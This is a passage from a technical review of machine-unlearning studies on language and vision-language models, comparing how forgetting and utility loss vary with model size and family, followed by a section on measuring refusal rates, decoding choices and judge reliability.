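| | Gradient ascent | 0.019 | 0.051 | 0.633 | 0.056 | 0.133 | 0.867 |
| | Gradient difference | 0.130 | 0.048 | 0.852 | 0.128 | 0.322 | 0.978 |
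| | NPO | 0.074 | 0.047 | 0.763 | 0.091 | 0.228 | 0.936 |
| | RMU | 0.128 | 0.186 | 0.726 | 0.087 | 0.236 | 0.622 |

When gradient ascent removed the popular facts, the retain score fell by 0.05 at 1B, 0.25 at 3B and 0.58 at 8B. These drops are hard to compare directly because the 1B model's score started at only 0.129. As a share of the starting score, the drops were 40% at 1B, 74% at 3B and 59% at 8B. For NPO, they were 30%, 63% and 16%. Only RMU's relative drop grew with each increase in model size, from 22% to 28% to 40%.

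The two smaller models would also fail a competence screen on much of this benchmark, since they scored 0.16 and 0.21 on the rare facts even after fine-tuning. Borisiuk and colleagues accept that this limits what their unlearning results can show, and they treat 8B as the smallest useful size. That leaves only one size with good data, which isn't enough to establish a trend.

At 8B, the comparison between popular and rare facts is more informative, but the models had not forgotten equal amounts. Gradient ascent removed 81% of the popular facts and destroyed 59% of the knowledge it was meant to keep. When it was used on rare facts, it removed only 35% of them and destroyed 12% of that knowledge. With NPO, the damage was roughly proportional to the forgetting. Removing 59% of the popular facts destroyed 16% of the knowledge meant to be kept, and removing 21% of the rare facts destroyed 5%.

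Small changes in training could also have produced very different results. On the 8B model with a larger forget set (15% of the facts), gradient ascent had almost no effect at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ but caused near-total collapse at $2\times10^{-5}$. The score on rare facts fell from 0.941 to 0.021 and the retain score from 0.985 to 0.038. Enlarging the forget set had a similar effect, since two epochs on more facts means more training. At the study's usual learning rate, gradient ascent removed 1% of the popular facts from a 5% forget set, 81% from a 10% set and all of them from a 15% set, where the retain score fell to zero. Because the outcome changes this abruptly, one shared setting is unlikely to affect a 1B and an 8B model equally strongly.

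Gemma 7B is another example. At the shared settings, gradient ascent nearly halved its score on rare facts but lowered its score on popular facts only from 0.910 to 0.854.

### Less forgetting and less damage in a 13B model

In *Before Forgetting, Learn to Remember*, Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared the 7B and 13B versions of LLaVA-1.5. They noticed that vision-language models often fail to learn the invented facts in earlier benchmarks, so there is little to unlearn. Their benchmark has 20 invented people, with 100 images and 100 questions for each. After fine-tuning, the 7B model gave the exact personal detail in 91.5% of its answers and the 13B model in 96.4%.

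They then unlearned a fifth of the people, with the same learning rate, adapter rank and number of epochs at both sizes. The table shows how often each model still gave the right detail when the question named the person.

| Method | Forgotten people, 7B | 13B | Retained people, 7B | 13B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gradient ascent | 27.1% | 40.0% | 56.7% | 68.3% |
| Gradient difference | 28.6% | 40.7% | 74.6% | 78.1% |
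| KL Min | 27.1% | 40.0% | 56.7% | 67.9% |
| DPO | 42.1% | 44.6% | 71.4% | 64.7% |
| NPO | 21.8% | 36.1% | 50.5% | 63.0% |

The 13B model forgot less with every method and, except with DPO, also kept more knowledge about the people it was not meant to forget. Kwon and colleagues suggest that larger models store information more redundantly, which makes it harder to erase. But the shared settings may have changed the 13B model less, which would also reduce both forgetting and unintended loss of knowledge.

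DPO is the only method that allows a roughly fair comparison, because it removed about 54% of the forgotten people's details from both models, measured against their overall scores after fine-tuning. The 7B model lost 22% of what it knew about the retained people, while the 13B model lost 33%. On questions that showed a picture without naming the person, DPO removed less from the 13B model, but that model still did slightly worse on the retained people (61.6% against 63.4%). These results suggest that the larger model did worse on nearby knowledge. The evidence is weak because it comes from one method on one pair of models, but it shows how much the effect of model size can depend on whether the models being compared have forgotten similar amounts.

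Zaradoukas, Prenkaj and Kasneci (2026), in *Reinforcement Unlearning via Group Relative Policy Optimization*, also report that unlearning is harder in larger models. Their reinforcement learning method, PURGE, gives the model a reward of 1 if its answer avoids a list of about 50 terms connected with the person to be forgotten, and 0 otherwise. They tested it on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5B, 1.5B and 3B parameters, using celebrities the models knew from pretraining. After unlearning, larger models scored higher on tests of what they were meant to forget, while general abilities stayed about the same at all three sizes.

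Larger models usually know more about celebrities before unlearning, though, and PURGE removes only a modest part of that knowledge. On Phi-3-mini, it lowered the score on questions about the forgotten people by about a fifth, from 52.3% to 42.2%. If it lowered scores by a fifth at every size, larger models would still score higher afterwards, so their higher scores don't show that they resist unlearning.

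### Wider image classifiers

Alon and Dar (2025), in *How Does Overparameterization Affect Machine Unlearning of Deep Neural Networks?*, tuned every method separately at every size. They trained image classifiers, including ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, and changed only the width of the layers, with three seeds. For each of five unlearning methods and each width, they chose the settings that minimised

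$$(1-\lambda)\,S_{\text{goal}}+\lambda\,S_{\text{util}},$$

where $S_{\text{goal}}$ measures how far the network is from the unlearning goal, $S_{\text{util}}$ is the increase in its error on new images, and $\lambda$ sets their relative importance.

The unlearning had two goals. For privacy, an attacker should be unable to tell a forgotten image from one the network never saw. For removing bias, the network should stop giving the forgotten images their old labels. Networks wide enough to fit practically all their training data usually did better on both, with a reasonable loss of accuracy. Removing bias worked well only with methods that train on the forget set.

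Narrow networks could look good on privacy because they had memorised less, so some were already fairly private before unlearning and needed little change. Alon and Dar also looked at where unlearning changed the networks' predictions. In wide networks, it could change predictions close to the forgotten images and leave them mostly unchanged elsewhere, which suggests that spare capacity makes unlearning more precise.

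### Why the studies disagree

The most likely reason for the results on LLaVA and Llama 3 is that both studies used the same settings at every model size. Kwon and colleagues got the pattern that weaker unlearning updates would produce. Alon and Dar tuned their settings at each width and found an advantage for larger networks. Their networks and goals were very different from those in the other two studies, so the contrast is only suggestive, but the LLaVA experiment would be easy to repeat with a learning-rate search at each size.

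Scores near their ceiling can also make larger models seem resistant to unlearning. Once a model answers every question correctly, its score no longer reflects how much probability it gives the correct answers. Suppose a small model and a large one both answer correctly, but the small one gives the right token a probability of 60% and the large one gives it 99.99%. Unlearning has to lower the token's log-odds by only 0.4 to bring its probability down to 50% in the small model, but by 9.2 in the large one. With the same amount of training, the small model's score may collapse while the large model's hardly moves, even if both models have changed equally. The 8B Llama scored a perfect 1.000 on the popular facts before unlearning, so this could have affected its results. Reporting the probability of the correct answer as well as the score would help detect this problem.

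The difference between invented and pretrained facts explains less of the disagreement. Pretrained knowledge fades more slowly during unlearning, and larger models have more of it. But this difference can't explain why the larger LLaVA model forgot less while the larger Qwen models ended up with about the same residual knowledge as the smaller ones, because TOFU and the LLaVA benchmark both use invented people.

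The Llama 3 results are harder to interpret because the same question can test different kinds of knowledge at different model sizes. Before any fine-tuning, the 8B model already scored 0.54 on the most popular 15% of facts, while the 1B model scored 0.10. Removing those facts therefore mostly means removing pretraining knowledge from the 8B model, but mostly means undoing recent fine-tuning in the 1B model.

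Redundancy is a plausible explanation for the GPT-2 results. If a larger model stores a fact in a way that both questions and biographies can reach, blocking the questions need not affect the biographies. Redundancy doesn't always protect a fact, however. Shah, Hu and Le (2025), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, tested this with 1,200 prompts about Harry Potter and 1,200 about US senators. They built a network of the people, places and things that appear together in the source texts, and gave each prompt $x$ an entanglement score:

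$$\sum_{n\in N_x}\text{freq}(n)\times 0.85^{\,\text{hops}(n)}.$$

Here $N_x$ is the set of entities named in the prompt, $\text{freq}(n)$ is how often the prompt names entity $n$, and $\text{hops}(n)$ is the number of steps from $n$ to the nearest main figure. A prompt scores highly if it names many entities close to the main figures.

Before unlearning, models recalled highly entangled facts more often, with average correlations between 0.39 and 0.51. Shah and colleagues then applied two unlearning methods. WHP, named after the paper *Who's Harry Potter?*, trains the model to continue the prompts with generic text. It weakened the correlation to between 0.16 and 0.33, so entangled facts were still more likely to survive than other facts. KL Min, which is based on gradient ascent, reversed the correlation to between −0.14 and −0.25, so entangled facts became less likely to survive than other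 facts.

They also rewrote prompts to mention more or fewer connected entities while keeping the question the same. Adding entities raised recall from 11% to 69% after WHP, but lowered it from 13% to 4% after gradient ascent. The increase may have occurred because the extra names acted as hints. The decrease is harder to explain that way, unless gradient ascent had made the model avoid the right answer whenever those names appeared.

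The reversal under gradient ascent occurred in all four models tested, from OPT-2.7B to Llama-2-13B. Those models come from three families, so the results are weak evidence about the effect of size itself. But they show that better-connected knowledge can be easier or harder to remove depending on the method. If larger models store facts more redundantly, we can't tell from that alone whether those facts will be easier or harder to remove.

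Larger models should be better at forgetting one thing while keeping another, because they have spare capacity. The evidence from image classifiers may apply best to small sets of fine-tuned facts, which a large language model can memorise almost perfectly. Whether it applies to pretraining data is less clear, because even very large models don't memorise most of that data. The DPO result on LLaVA also conflicts with this expectation, since the larger model lost more of the nearby knowledge.

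### Whether utility loss shrinks with size

The best evidence that larger models lose less from unlearning comes from tests of general ability. Borisiuk and colleagues measured MMLU and HellaSwag scores before and after removing the popular facts. The table shows the losses in percentage points.

| Method | MMLU, 1B | 3B | 8B | HellaSwag, 1B | 3B | 8B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gradient ascent | 4.9 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 3.3 | 4.3 | 3.9 |
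| Gradient difference | 4.5 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 3.4 | 4.5 | 4.4 |
| NPO | 4.8 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 3.3 | 4.3 | 3.9 |
| RMU | 8.3 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 3.4 | 4.1 | 3.6 |

The MMLU losses shrink sharply as model size increases. With gradient ascent, the 1B model lost 26% of its above-chance score, the 3B model 6% and the 8B model 3%. But the same models' HellaSwag losses are about equal at every size.

Gradient difference removed almost none of the popular facts from the 8B model and left its retained knowledge intact, but its HellaSwag score still fell by 4.4 points. Gradient ascent removed 81% of those facts and lowered the score by 3.9 points. Most of the loss must therefore come from something other than forgetting. The "before" scores may come from models that had not yet been fine-tuned on the benchmark's facts, in which case the losses include the effect of that fine-tuning.

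The same problem may affect the 1B model's MMLU scores. When Borisiuk and colleagues removed rare facts from that model, gradient ascent removed 88% of them and lowered its score by 4.6 points, while gradient difference removed 19% and lowered it by 5.0. Perhaps any fine-tuning on these facts lowers a 1B model's score by about five points. If so, larger models would be more resistant to the side effects of fine-tuning in general, not just those of unlearning.

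LLaVA shows a similar benefit on MMBench, a general test for vision-language models. The 7B model lost between 0.6 and 2.6 points, depending on the method, and the 13B model lost between 0.3 and 0.7. With most methods the 13B model also forgot less, which gives it an advantage in this comparison. With DPO, the two models forgot about the same amount, and the 7B model lost 1.7 points while the 13B model lost 0.7. These losses are again measured against the base model, so they may also include the effect of learning about the invented people.

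With DPO, the larger model lost less general ability but more knowledge about the people it was meant to remember. Other results fit this pattern. PINT removed most of Llama-3-70B's measured cybersecurity knowledge with almost no loss on MMLU, and the 32B Qwen3-VL model lost a slightly larger share of the facts it was meant to keep than the 8B version did.

Multiple-choice tests may also miss part of the damage. When Krishnan and colleagues unlearned facts from OLMo-7B, its scores on short versions of MMLU and HellaSwag did not fall, even in runs where it became much worse at answering ordinary questions.

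Di Gennaro and colleagues could show whether the loss of utility shrinks with model size in Qwen2.5 by reporting the utility of their fine-tuned models before unlearning, which would require no new training.

The effects of filtering unwanted text out of the pretraining data are easier to compare across model sizes than the effects of unlearning. Researchers can train two models at each size, one with the text and one without it, and compare them directly. They don't have to tune an unlearning method, and the filtered model is the retrained reference that unlearning studies usually lack. But each comparison takes two full pretraining runs, and filtering can't remove anything from a model that already exists.

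### The studies side by side

| Study | Models | Held equal | Forgetting as size grows | Utility loss as size grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Di Gennaro and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 0.5B to 7B | Family and fine-tuning data | Similar residual knowledge, from a higher starting point | Unknown, but final utility is higher |
| Krishnan and colleagues | GPT-2, 20M to 210M | Training data and epochs; unlearning settings only within pairs | Questions forgotten, but more of the biographies kept | No stated trend |
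| Borisiuk and colleagues | Llama 3, 1B to 8B | Learning rate, adapter rank and epochs | Differs between methods | Smaller on MMLU, similar on HellaSwag, mixed on retained facts |
| Kwon and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5, 7B and 13B | Learning rate, adapter rank and epochs | Less forgetting, about equal with DPO | Smaller on MMBench, mixed on retained people |
| Zaradoukas and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 0.5B to 3B | Family and method | More residual knowledge, but removed share unknown | Little loss at any size |
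| Shah and colleagues | Four models in three families, 2.7B to 13B | Prompts and methods | Gradient ascent hits entangled facts hardest in all four models | No stated trend |
| Alon and Dar | Image classifiers of varying width | Architecture and tuning procedure | Usually better | Reasonable in wide networks |

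## How unlearning results change with model family

The same unlearning method can give very different results in different model families, even when the models are similar in size. One method removed roughly the same share of knowledge about five people from a 7B LLaVA model and an 8B Qwen model. It also removed 7% of the LLaVA model's knowledge about everyone else, and 40% of the Qwen model's. In some studies, methods rank the same way in every family, and in others the ranking reverses. Most of these studies reused the same settings across families, so part of the difference probably comes from not tuning the settings for each family.

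### Forgetting five people

The LLaVA and Qwen figures come from Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), who tested six vision-language models from three families in *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?* They invented 60 people and gave each one 25 attributes and about 24 images, including faces, fingerprints and documents. They fine-tuned every model on direct questions about all 60 people, unlearned five of them, and then asked four kinds of question:

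- Attribute access: what is this person's address, given a name, face or fingerprint?
- Identity access: who is this, given a detail, document or image?
- Identity binding: do these two pieces of evidence belong to the same person?
- Identity reconstruction: who is this person's friend, or how are these two people related?

A response counts as correct if it contains the right answer. The right answer to every binding question is "yes", and LLaVA-1.5-7B answered "yes" to all 480 of them before it had learned about anyone, so its binding scores don't measure forgetting.

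The table shows attribute access. Before unlearning, every model answered 98.57% of these questions correctly for the five people and nearly 100% for the others. In the last two columns, the floor is each model's score before it learned about the people. MMUN-Vis is a version of MMUnlearner, a method that updates only the parameters that matter most for the forget set. MMUN-Vis updates only those in the part of the model that processes images.

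| Method | Model | Forgotten people | Other people | Removed share | Share lost on others |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gradient ascent | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 97.62% | 99.70% | 1% | 0% |
| | Qwen3-VL-8B | 91.90% | 99.39% | 7% | 1% |
| | Llama-3.2-11B | 58.10% | 90.48% | 42% | 10% |
| | LLaVA-1.5-13B | 54.76% | 66.45% | 50% | 37% |
| MMUN-Vis | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 25.71% | 93.90% | 85% | 7% |
| | Qwen3-VL-8B | 19.52% | 62.81% | 87% | 40% |

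Sun and colleagues used one learning rate per method for all six models, so a rate that was too low may explain why gradient ascent did nothing to LLaVA-1.5-7B. Tuning is a weaker explanation for the two MMUN-Vis results, because both models forgot almost equal amounts, but a lower rate might still have done less damage to Qwen.

Llama-3.2-11B also forgot less than its attribute score suggests. After gradient ascent, it gave fewer details about the five people, but it named the right person in 74.55% of the identity-access questions, up from 56.36% before unlearning.

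The effect of size also differed between families. With the version of MMUnlearner that updates the language part of the model, Qwen3-VL-8B forgot much more than Qwen3-VL-4B, scoring 14.29% on the people to be forgotten compared with 44.76%. But the 8B model scored only 64.03% on the other people, compared with 93.68% for the 4B model. The two LLaVA sizes both scored 42.38% on the people to be forgotten and about 94.5% on the others. When Sun and colleagues targeted one person instead of five, LLaVA's 7B model scored 28.57% on that person and the 13B model 69.05%.

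They conclude that neither the direction nor the magnitude of the effect of model size carries over between families. The evidence supports this well for fixed settings, but whether it would hold after tuning each model is an open question.

### A reversed ranking in Llama 3.1 and Qwen3

Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Truly Forget?*, compare two text models of the same size, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. They unlearned 5% of TOFU's authors and measured how much the words in each answer overlapped with those in the correct one. Before unlearning, Llama scored about 50% on both the forget set and the retain set, and Qwen about 43.5%. The table shows what share of those scores each model lost:

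| Method | Forget score lost, Llama | Qwen | Retain score lost, Llama | Qwen |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gradient difference | 13% | 52% | 3% | 26% |
| KL Min | 4% | 61% | 0% | 56% |
| NPO | 46% | 50% | 31% | 43% |

KL Min removed the least from Llama and the most from Qwen. On Qwen, though, it damaged the retain set almost as much as the forget set.

The learning rate was $10^{-5}$ throughout, which may have been too low for gradient difference and KL Min on Llama. NPO allows a fairer comparison because it lowered the forget score by similar proportions, 46% in Llama and 50% in Qwen. The retain score fell by 31% in Llama and 43% in Qwen, so Qwen still did worse, but by much less than with the other two methods. Lin and colleagues' confidence intervals account for the choice of questions but not for variation between training runs.

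The two models also lost different facts. After NPO, Qwen's score on questions asking for an author's name fell from 51.0% to 1.7%, while Llama's fell from 59.1% to 37.3%. On questions about the authors' parents, Llama's score fell more, from 50.8% to 18.8%, while Qwen's fell from 46.1% to 31.0%. These categories have only 10 and 20 questions, so the exact sizes of the drops are uncertain.

Lin and colleagues then gave the unlearned models a search tool. Qwen returned an empty answer to 24–58% of the questions, depending on the method, while Llama never did. An empty answer scores zero, so it looks like perfect forgetting. Lin and colleagues didn't test the original models with the tool, so unlearning may not be the cause of the empty answers.

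### The same ranking in Llama 3, Mixtral and Aya

Methods can also rank the same way in different families. *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models* (Lizzo and Heck, 2026) tested the same methods on Llama 3, Mixtral and Aya-23, a model trained for many languages. When the task was to unlearn a tenth of TOFU's fictional authors in English, gradient ascent and KL Min reduced utility to zero in all three models. NPO left between 22% and 37% of the original utility. Gradient difference left at least 90%, but its forget quality was close to zero in all three. Only Lizzo and Heck's own method, UNLEARN, passed their threshold for successful forgetting in all three models, with at least 92% of utility left. UNLEARN searches the weights for the directions that encode the facts and removes them.

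This agreement is partly to be expected, because a method that destroys every model will always rank near the bottom. Still, it suggests that researchers can rule out some bad methods without testing them in every family. Das and Roy's LOCUS also did best in all three families they tried.

The differences between families grew when Lizzo and Heck unlearned in English and tested in Spanish. FLAT, a method that needs only the forget set, preserved at least 96% of utility in English in all three models. In Spanish, it preserved 71% in Llama 3, 55% in Mixtral and 45% in Aya-23. Testing only in English would therefore have missed most of the damage and nearly all of the difference between families.

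### Different damage at equal forgetting

*Reasoning Model Unlearning* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2025) applied RMU to two models that DeepSeek had trained to imitate the step-by-step reasoning of its R1 model, one based on Llama-8B and the other on Qwen-14B. RMU lowered their WMDP scores to 30.7% and 30.6%, which removed 84% of the Llama model's above-chance score and 89% of the Qwen model's.

The Llama model then lost 25% of its above-chance score on MMLU, while the Qwen model lost 11%. But the Qwen model lost more on three tests of mathematical and scientific reasoning, where its average fell by 17 points, from 65.7% to 48.9%, and the Llama model's fell by 3 points, from 52.7% to 49.5%. On 500 maths problems, the Qwen model fell from 93.8% to 72.9%, while the Llama model didn't get worse.

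These models differ in size as well as family, so either could explain the gap. The gap also shrank when the researchers trained with R²MU, which applies RMU to the model's written reasoning about the forget set and adds worked maths solutions to the retain set. This left the average reasoning score within 0.1 points of the original for Llama and within 2.7 points for Qwen. Without the maths solutions, the averages fell to 0% and 17%. Much of the original difference therefore seems to depend on what the retain set covers.

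R²MU worked less well in the experiment by Sun and colleagues. It returned Llama-3.2-11B and all three Qwen3-VL models to about the attribute scores they had before learning about any of the 60 people, which means it removed what they had learned about the other 55 people as well as the five targets.

### Two models of 3B and 4B

*Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (Ronchetti, 2026) found a larger contrast between Qwen3.5-4B and IBM's Granite-4.2-3B. The method uses gradient ascent on texts about cyberattacks but blocks any change along the directions the model uses most for harmless security questions. With the same settings, Qwen lost about one point on each test, falling from 49.3% to 48.0% on the cybersecurity part of WMDP and from 73.9% to 72.9% on MMLU. Granite fell from 38.4% to 28.1% on WMDP and from 52.4% to 32.3% on MMLU. It lost about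 three quarters of its above-chance score on both tests, so the damage was not limited to cybersecurity.

Qwen did, however, answer fewer hazardous requests after the procedure (3.9%, down from 22.5%). SmolLM3-3B answered nearly all of them both before and after. Ronchetti suggests that suppressing technical text pushes a model towards refusing only if it already tends to refuse. This is plausible, but four models from four families can't establish it. Repeating the experiment on the base and instruction-tuned versions of one model would be a much better test.

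Ronchetti also tried a version that calculates the weight change directly, without training. Granite lost 52% of its above-chance cybersecurity score and 41% of its above-chance MMLU score, while Qwen lost 5% and 1%. A badly chosen learning rate can't explain this gap, because this version doesn't use one. The choice of layers could still explain it. Both versions edit the attention outputs in the last quarter of the layers, but the Qwen3.5 series mixes linear and ordinary attention, so the edit doesn't change quite the same component in the two models.

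### RMU from Zephyr to Llama 3 and Yi

Li and colleagues first tested RMU in 2024 on Zephyr-7B, Yi-34B and Mixtral-8x7B, but they compared it with other methods only on Zephyr, so they couldn't show whether it also outperformed those methods on Yi and Mixtral.

In *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) later compared RMU with their own method, UUE, on Llama-3-8B and Yi-34B. UUE adds small adapters that push activations for hazardous text away from the values that support the original answers, but only along directions that ordinary text barely uses.

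The paper's table lists Llama's original scores as 47.2% on biology and 70.8% on cybersecurity. These are probably swapped, since the other three models in the paper all score higher on biology than on cybersecurity. The following figures assume the scores are swapped.

| Method | Model | Biology removed | Cybersecurity removed | MMLU share lost |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| RMU | Llama-3-8B | 52% | 85% | 15% |
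| | Yi-34B | 48% | 84% | 4% |
| UUE | Llama-3-8B | 86% | over 100% | 11% |
| | Yi-34B | 60% | 90% | 3% |

UUE did outperform RMU on both models. RMU removed very similar shares from both, but Llama's MMLU score fell much more than Yi's. The Yi model is four times as large, which could explain its smaller loss.

In the same paper's run on Zephyr-7B, RMU removed 60% of the above-chance biology score, compared with 84% in the original work. The MMLU score fell by 18 points instead of one, although the newer paper focuses on MMLU subjects close to biology and cybersecurity, which should suffer more. The two research groups' results for this one model differ more than the results for Llama and Yi do, so we can learn very little about model families by comparing one paper's Llama results with another paper's Qwen results.

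### Mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. Unlearning can change this router, which dense models lack, so that it sends questions about the forget set to other experts. The model then stops answering, even though the original experts still hold the knowledge.

Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *GRIP*, measured how often this happens on two models with 14B and 30B total parameters and about 3B active. For each piece of retained text, they compared the set of experts before unlearning with the set afterwards:

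$$\text{routing stability}=\frac{\text{experts in both sets}}{\text{experts in either set}}.$$

If a token goes to eight experts and four of them stay the same, the stability is 4/12 = 0.33. Standard unlearning methods lowered it to between 0.21 and 0.45, so retained text kept only about a third to three fifths of its original experts. Forcing a model to use its original experts again recovered up to 11% of the supposedly removed knowledge.

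GRIP restricts changes to the router so that retained text keeps going to the same experts. It raised stability to at least 0.94, improved accuracy on retained material by up to 89%, and cut recovered knowledge to 3%. The damage shrank when Zhu and colleagues changed the routing, which is good evidence that routing causes part of the utility loss.

The retain loss can also protect experts unevenly. In *Routing-Aware Expert Calibration for Machine Unlearning in Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, Xie, Lin and colleagues (2026) show that with gradient difference, an expert receives the gradient

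$$-p_f\,\bar g_f+\lambda\,p_r\,\bar g_r,$$

where $p_f$ and $p_r$ are the shares of forget and retain tokens that the router sends to it, $\bar g_f$ and $\bar g_r$ are the average gradients from those tokens, and $\lambda$ is the retain weight. Suppose an expert handles 30% of the forget tokens but only 2% of the retain tokens. At $\lambda=1$, the forget gradient has 15 times the weight of the retain gradient. Raising $\lambda$ to 15 would balance them in this expert, but it would also hold back every expert that retain text uses often.

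Xie and colleagues' method, TRACE, trains only the experts that forget-set tokens activate unusually often, and gives extra weight to the retain-set tokens routed to those experts. On WMDP, it kept 9% more utility than the best competing method at a similar level of forgetting.

Neither paper compares a mixture-of-experts model with a dense one trained on the same data, so we don't know whether unlearning is harder overall in mixture-of-experts models. In Lizzo and Heck's English tests, the methods ranked in much the same order on Mixtral as on the two other models.

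### Other possible causes

For dense models, the causes are less certain. When a method does almost nothing in one family, its settings are the most likely explanation. For example, Gemma 7B kept most of its popular facts at settings that removed 81% of them from the 8B Llama model. But settings can't easily explain the results of Ronchetti's training-free edit.

All six models started at 98.57% accuracy in the experiment on invented people, so differences in prior knowledge, as measured by accuracy, don't explain the different results. The models may still have differed in confidence, because Sun and colleagues stopped fine-tuning each one once it stopped improving. Some may have trained for longer and learned the answers more firmly.

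Model families may store facts in different places, but the evidence is weak. MMUnlearner removed the most attributes with its image version on LLaVA-1.5-7B and with its language version on Qwen3-VL-8B, which seems to suggest that the facts are in different parts of the two models. But a third of the attribute questions contain no image, so changing only the image part should have left the forget score at about 32% or higher. It fell to 26% on LLaVA and 20% on Qwen, so the update presumably reached other parts as well.

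Within a single model, the choice of layers to edit affects unlearning. On Phi-1.5, *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* reports a word-overlap score of 0.32 on the forget set after edits to the middle layers and 0.66 after edits to the last layers. Nobody has repeated this test in a second family to see whether the best layers to edit differ.

Some indirect evidence suggests that tokenisation affects unlearning. When Lizzo and Heck unlearned facts in English with UNLEARN, Llama 3 and Aya-23 still failed the forgetting test in Hindi script but passed it when the same Hindi text was written in Latin letters. The Latin version probably shares more tokens with English. But Llama 3 also answered better in Latin letters before unlearning, so shared tokens may not be the reason. The experiment also compared scripts within each model, not tokenisers between families.

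The effect of normalisation layers on unlearning is only a guess, because none of these studies changed only the normalisation. These layers rescale activations as they pass through the model, and Gemma 3 uses more of them than Llama 3 does. RMU works by making some activations unusually large, so extra rescaling might weaken it.

The training recipe probably matters too, since it determines how often a model refuses and how well it reasons. Comparing OLMo-3's checkpoints from different training stages would test this directly.

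### What to retest in a new family

Someone moving a method that works on Zephyr-7B to a Qwen model should start by measuring the new model's forget score and refusal rate. They also need to retune the learning rate and retain weight, and choose the layers again if the method depends on them. Tuning at least two methods is worthwhile because they may rank differently on the new model.

The utility tests should cover what people will use the model for. MMLU alone would have missed most of the damage to the R1-based Qwen model, and English tests would have missed the damage to Aya-23's Spanish. The forget test should include questions in both directions, such as asking for a person's address and asking who lives at that address. It should also count empty answers and refusals.

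Measuring a mixture-of-experts model's routing stability on retained text takes only two passes through the data, one before unlearning and one after. Low stability is a reason to restrict or freeze the router and repeat the unlearning.

Finally, if seeds within one family differ as much as the two families do, the results don't show a family effect.

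## Comparing refusal between families and sizes

Released models from different families refuse very differently, and much of the difference seems to come from how developers train them after pretraining. The pretrained model also matters. When researchers gave three base models of about 8B parameters the same refusal training, one still answered 22% of a set of harmful prompts and another answered only 3%. Researchers have found no consistent effect of size.

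### Measuring the two errors

A refusal study should report the over-refusal rate and the harmful compliance rate separately. A single refusal rate depends on the prompts as much as on the model. If a share $q$ of the prompts is harmful, the overall rate is

$$P(\text{refusal})=(1-q)\,P(\text{refusal}\mid\text{harmless})+q\,P(\text{refusal}\mid\text{harmful}).$$

A model that refuses 5% of harmless prompts and 95% of harmful ones would refuse 5.7% of all prompts on OR-Bench, where 655 of 81,014 prompts are harmful. It would refuse 45% of all prompts on XSTest, where 200 of 450 are harmful.

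The mix of prompts also affects comparisons between topics. A model may seem oversensitive about one religion only because the benchmark contains more hateful prompts about it. Al Hasan and Biswas correct for this by giving every topic $C$ the same mix:

$$P_{\text{adj}}(\text{refusal}\mid C)=\sum_{t}P(\text{refusal}\mid C,t)\,P(t),$$

where $t$ is either harmless or harmful and $P(t)$ is its share of the whole benchmark. Suppose a model refuses 10% of harmless and 90% of harmful prompts on every topic. If 80% of the prompts on one topic are harmful, its raw refusal rate there is 74%. With an even mix it is 50%, so 24 points of the raw rate come from the benchmark. In their own data the correction was small, at most 1.16 points for Llama-3-8B. It isn't needed for ranking models that all answered the same prompts.

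### Templates and decoding

Chat models take input in a template, a fixed pattern of markers showing where the user's message ends and the model's answer begins. Refusal training normally uses the developer's own template, so a model may refuse less when prompted with another family's. Al Hasan and Biswas used each model's own template, with a common fallback for models without one. Some templates also add a default instruction before the conversation or turn a model's written reasoning on or off, and both settings belong in the experiment's report.

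The next choice is decoding, the rule for picking each token. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token. Sampling picks tokens at random according to the model's probabilities, and a higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more common. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) notes that XSTest and two other common benchmarks don't specify a decoding procedure that keeps refusals stable as the temperature changes. Two studies can therefore use the same benchmark and get different refusal rates for the same model.

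*The Instability of Safety* (2025) measured how often a prompt got a refusal with one seed and an answer with another. Over five seeds, this happened to 12–24% of prompts at temperature 1, depending on the model, and to 5–12% even at temperature 0 (greedy decoding). Small differences in GPU arithmetic probably cause some of the flips at temperature 0, and an inconsistent judge causes others. For Qwen 2.5, the judge accounted for at least 9 of these 81 flips.

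In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) also found that refusals varied between identical runs. They ran one of their fine-tuned Gemma models twice with greedy decoding on the same hardware and software, and 18 of 256 harmless prompts (7%) changed from a refusal to an answer. A difference of a few percentage points between two models therefore means little without repeated runs. A sensible default is greedy decoding for the main comparison, plus several sampled runs at the temperature people use in practice.

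When a model is accessed through an API, a separate safety filter can block requests. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sent 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models, and in 2% of cases the API returned an error because of such a filter. Those cases need their own category because they don't show how the model would have responded.

### Choosing judges

Comparisons of refusal need a judge that can detect the error being measured. Nguyen and colleagues checked one Gemma model's answers to harmless XSTest prompts in two ways. A search for typical refusal phrases found an over-refusal rate of 36.0%, while LlamaGuard-3, a classifier for harmful content, found 0.0%. LlamaGuard-3 missed the over-refusals because it correctly classified them as harmless text. Phrase matching misses refusals with unusual wording, which is a problem when comparing families because they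 word their refusals differently.

Language models can judge both over-refusal and harmful compliance, but they agree much more about over-refusal. Al Hasan and Biswas used Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-32B to sort each response into refusal, safe compliance or unsafe compliance. The over-refusal rates measured by the two judges were almost perfectly correlated ($r=0.990$), while the correlation for harmful compliance was only 0.356. The judges disagreed mostly about answers that included a disclaimer or gave only indirect help.

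Low rates are especially sensitive to the judge. If a model's true harmful compliance rate is $h$, and the judge wrongly calls a share $f$ of safe responses unsafe, the measured rate is about

$$h+f(1-h),$$

even if the judge catches every unsafe response. With $h=0.1\%$ and $f=1\%$ the measured rate is 1.1%, nearly all of it judge error. The two judges put Llama-3.1-8B at 0.11% and 1.12% on ToxiGen, a large set of prompts about demographic groups. A difference of one point in strictness would be enough to explain that.

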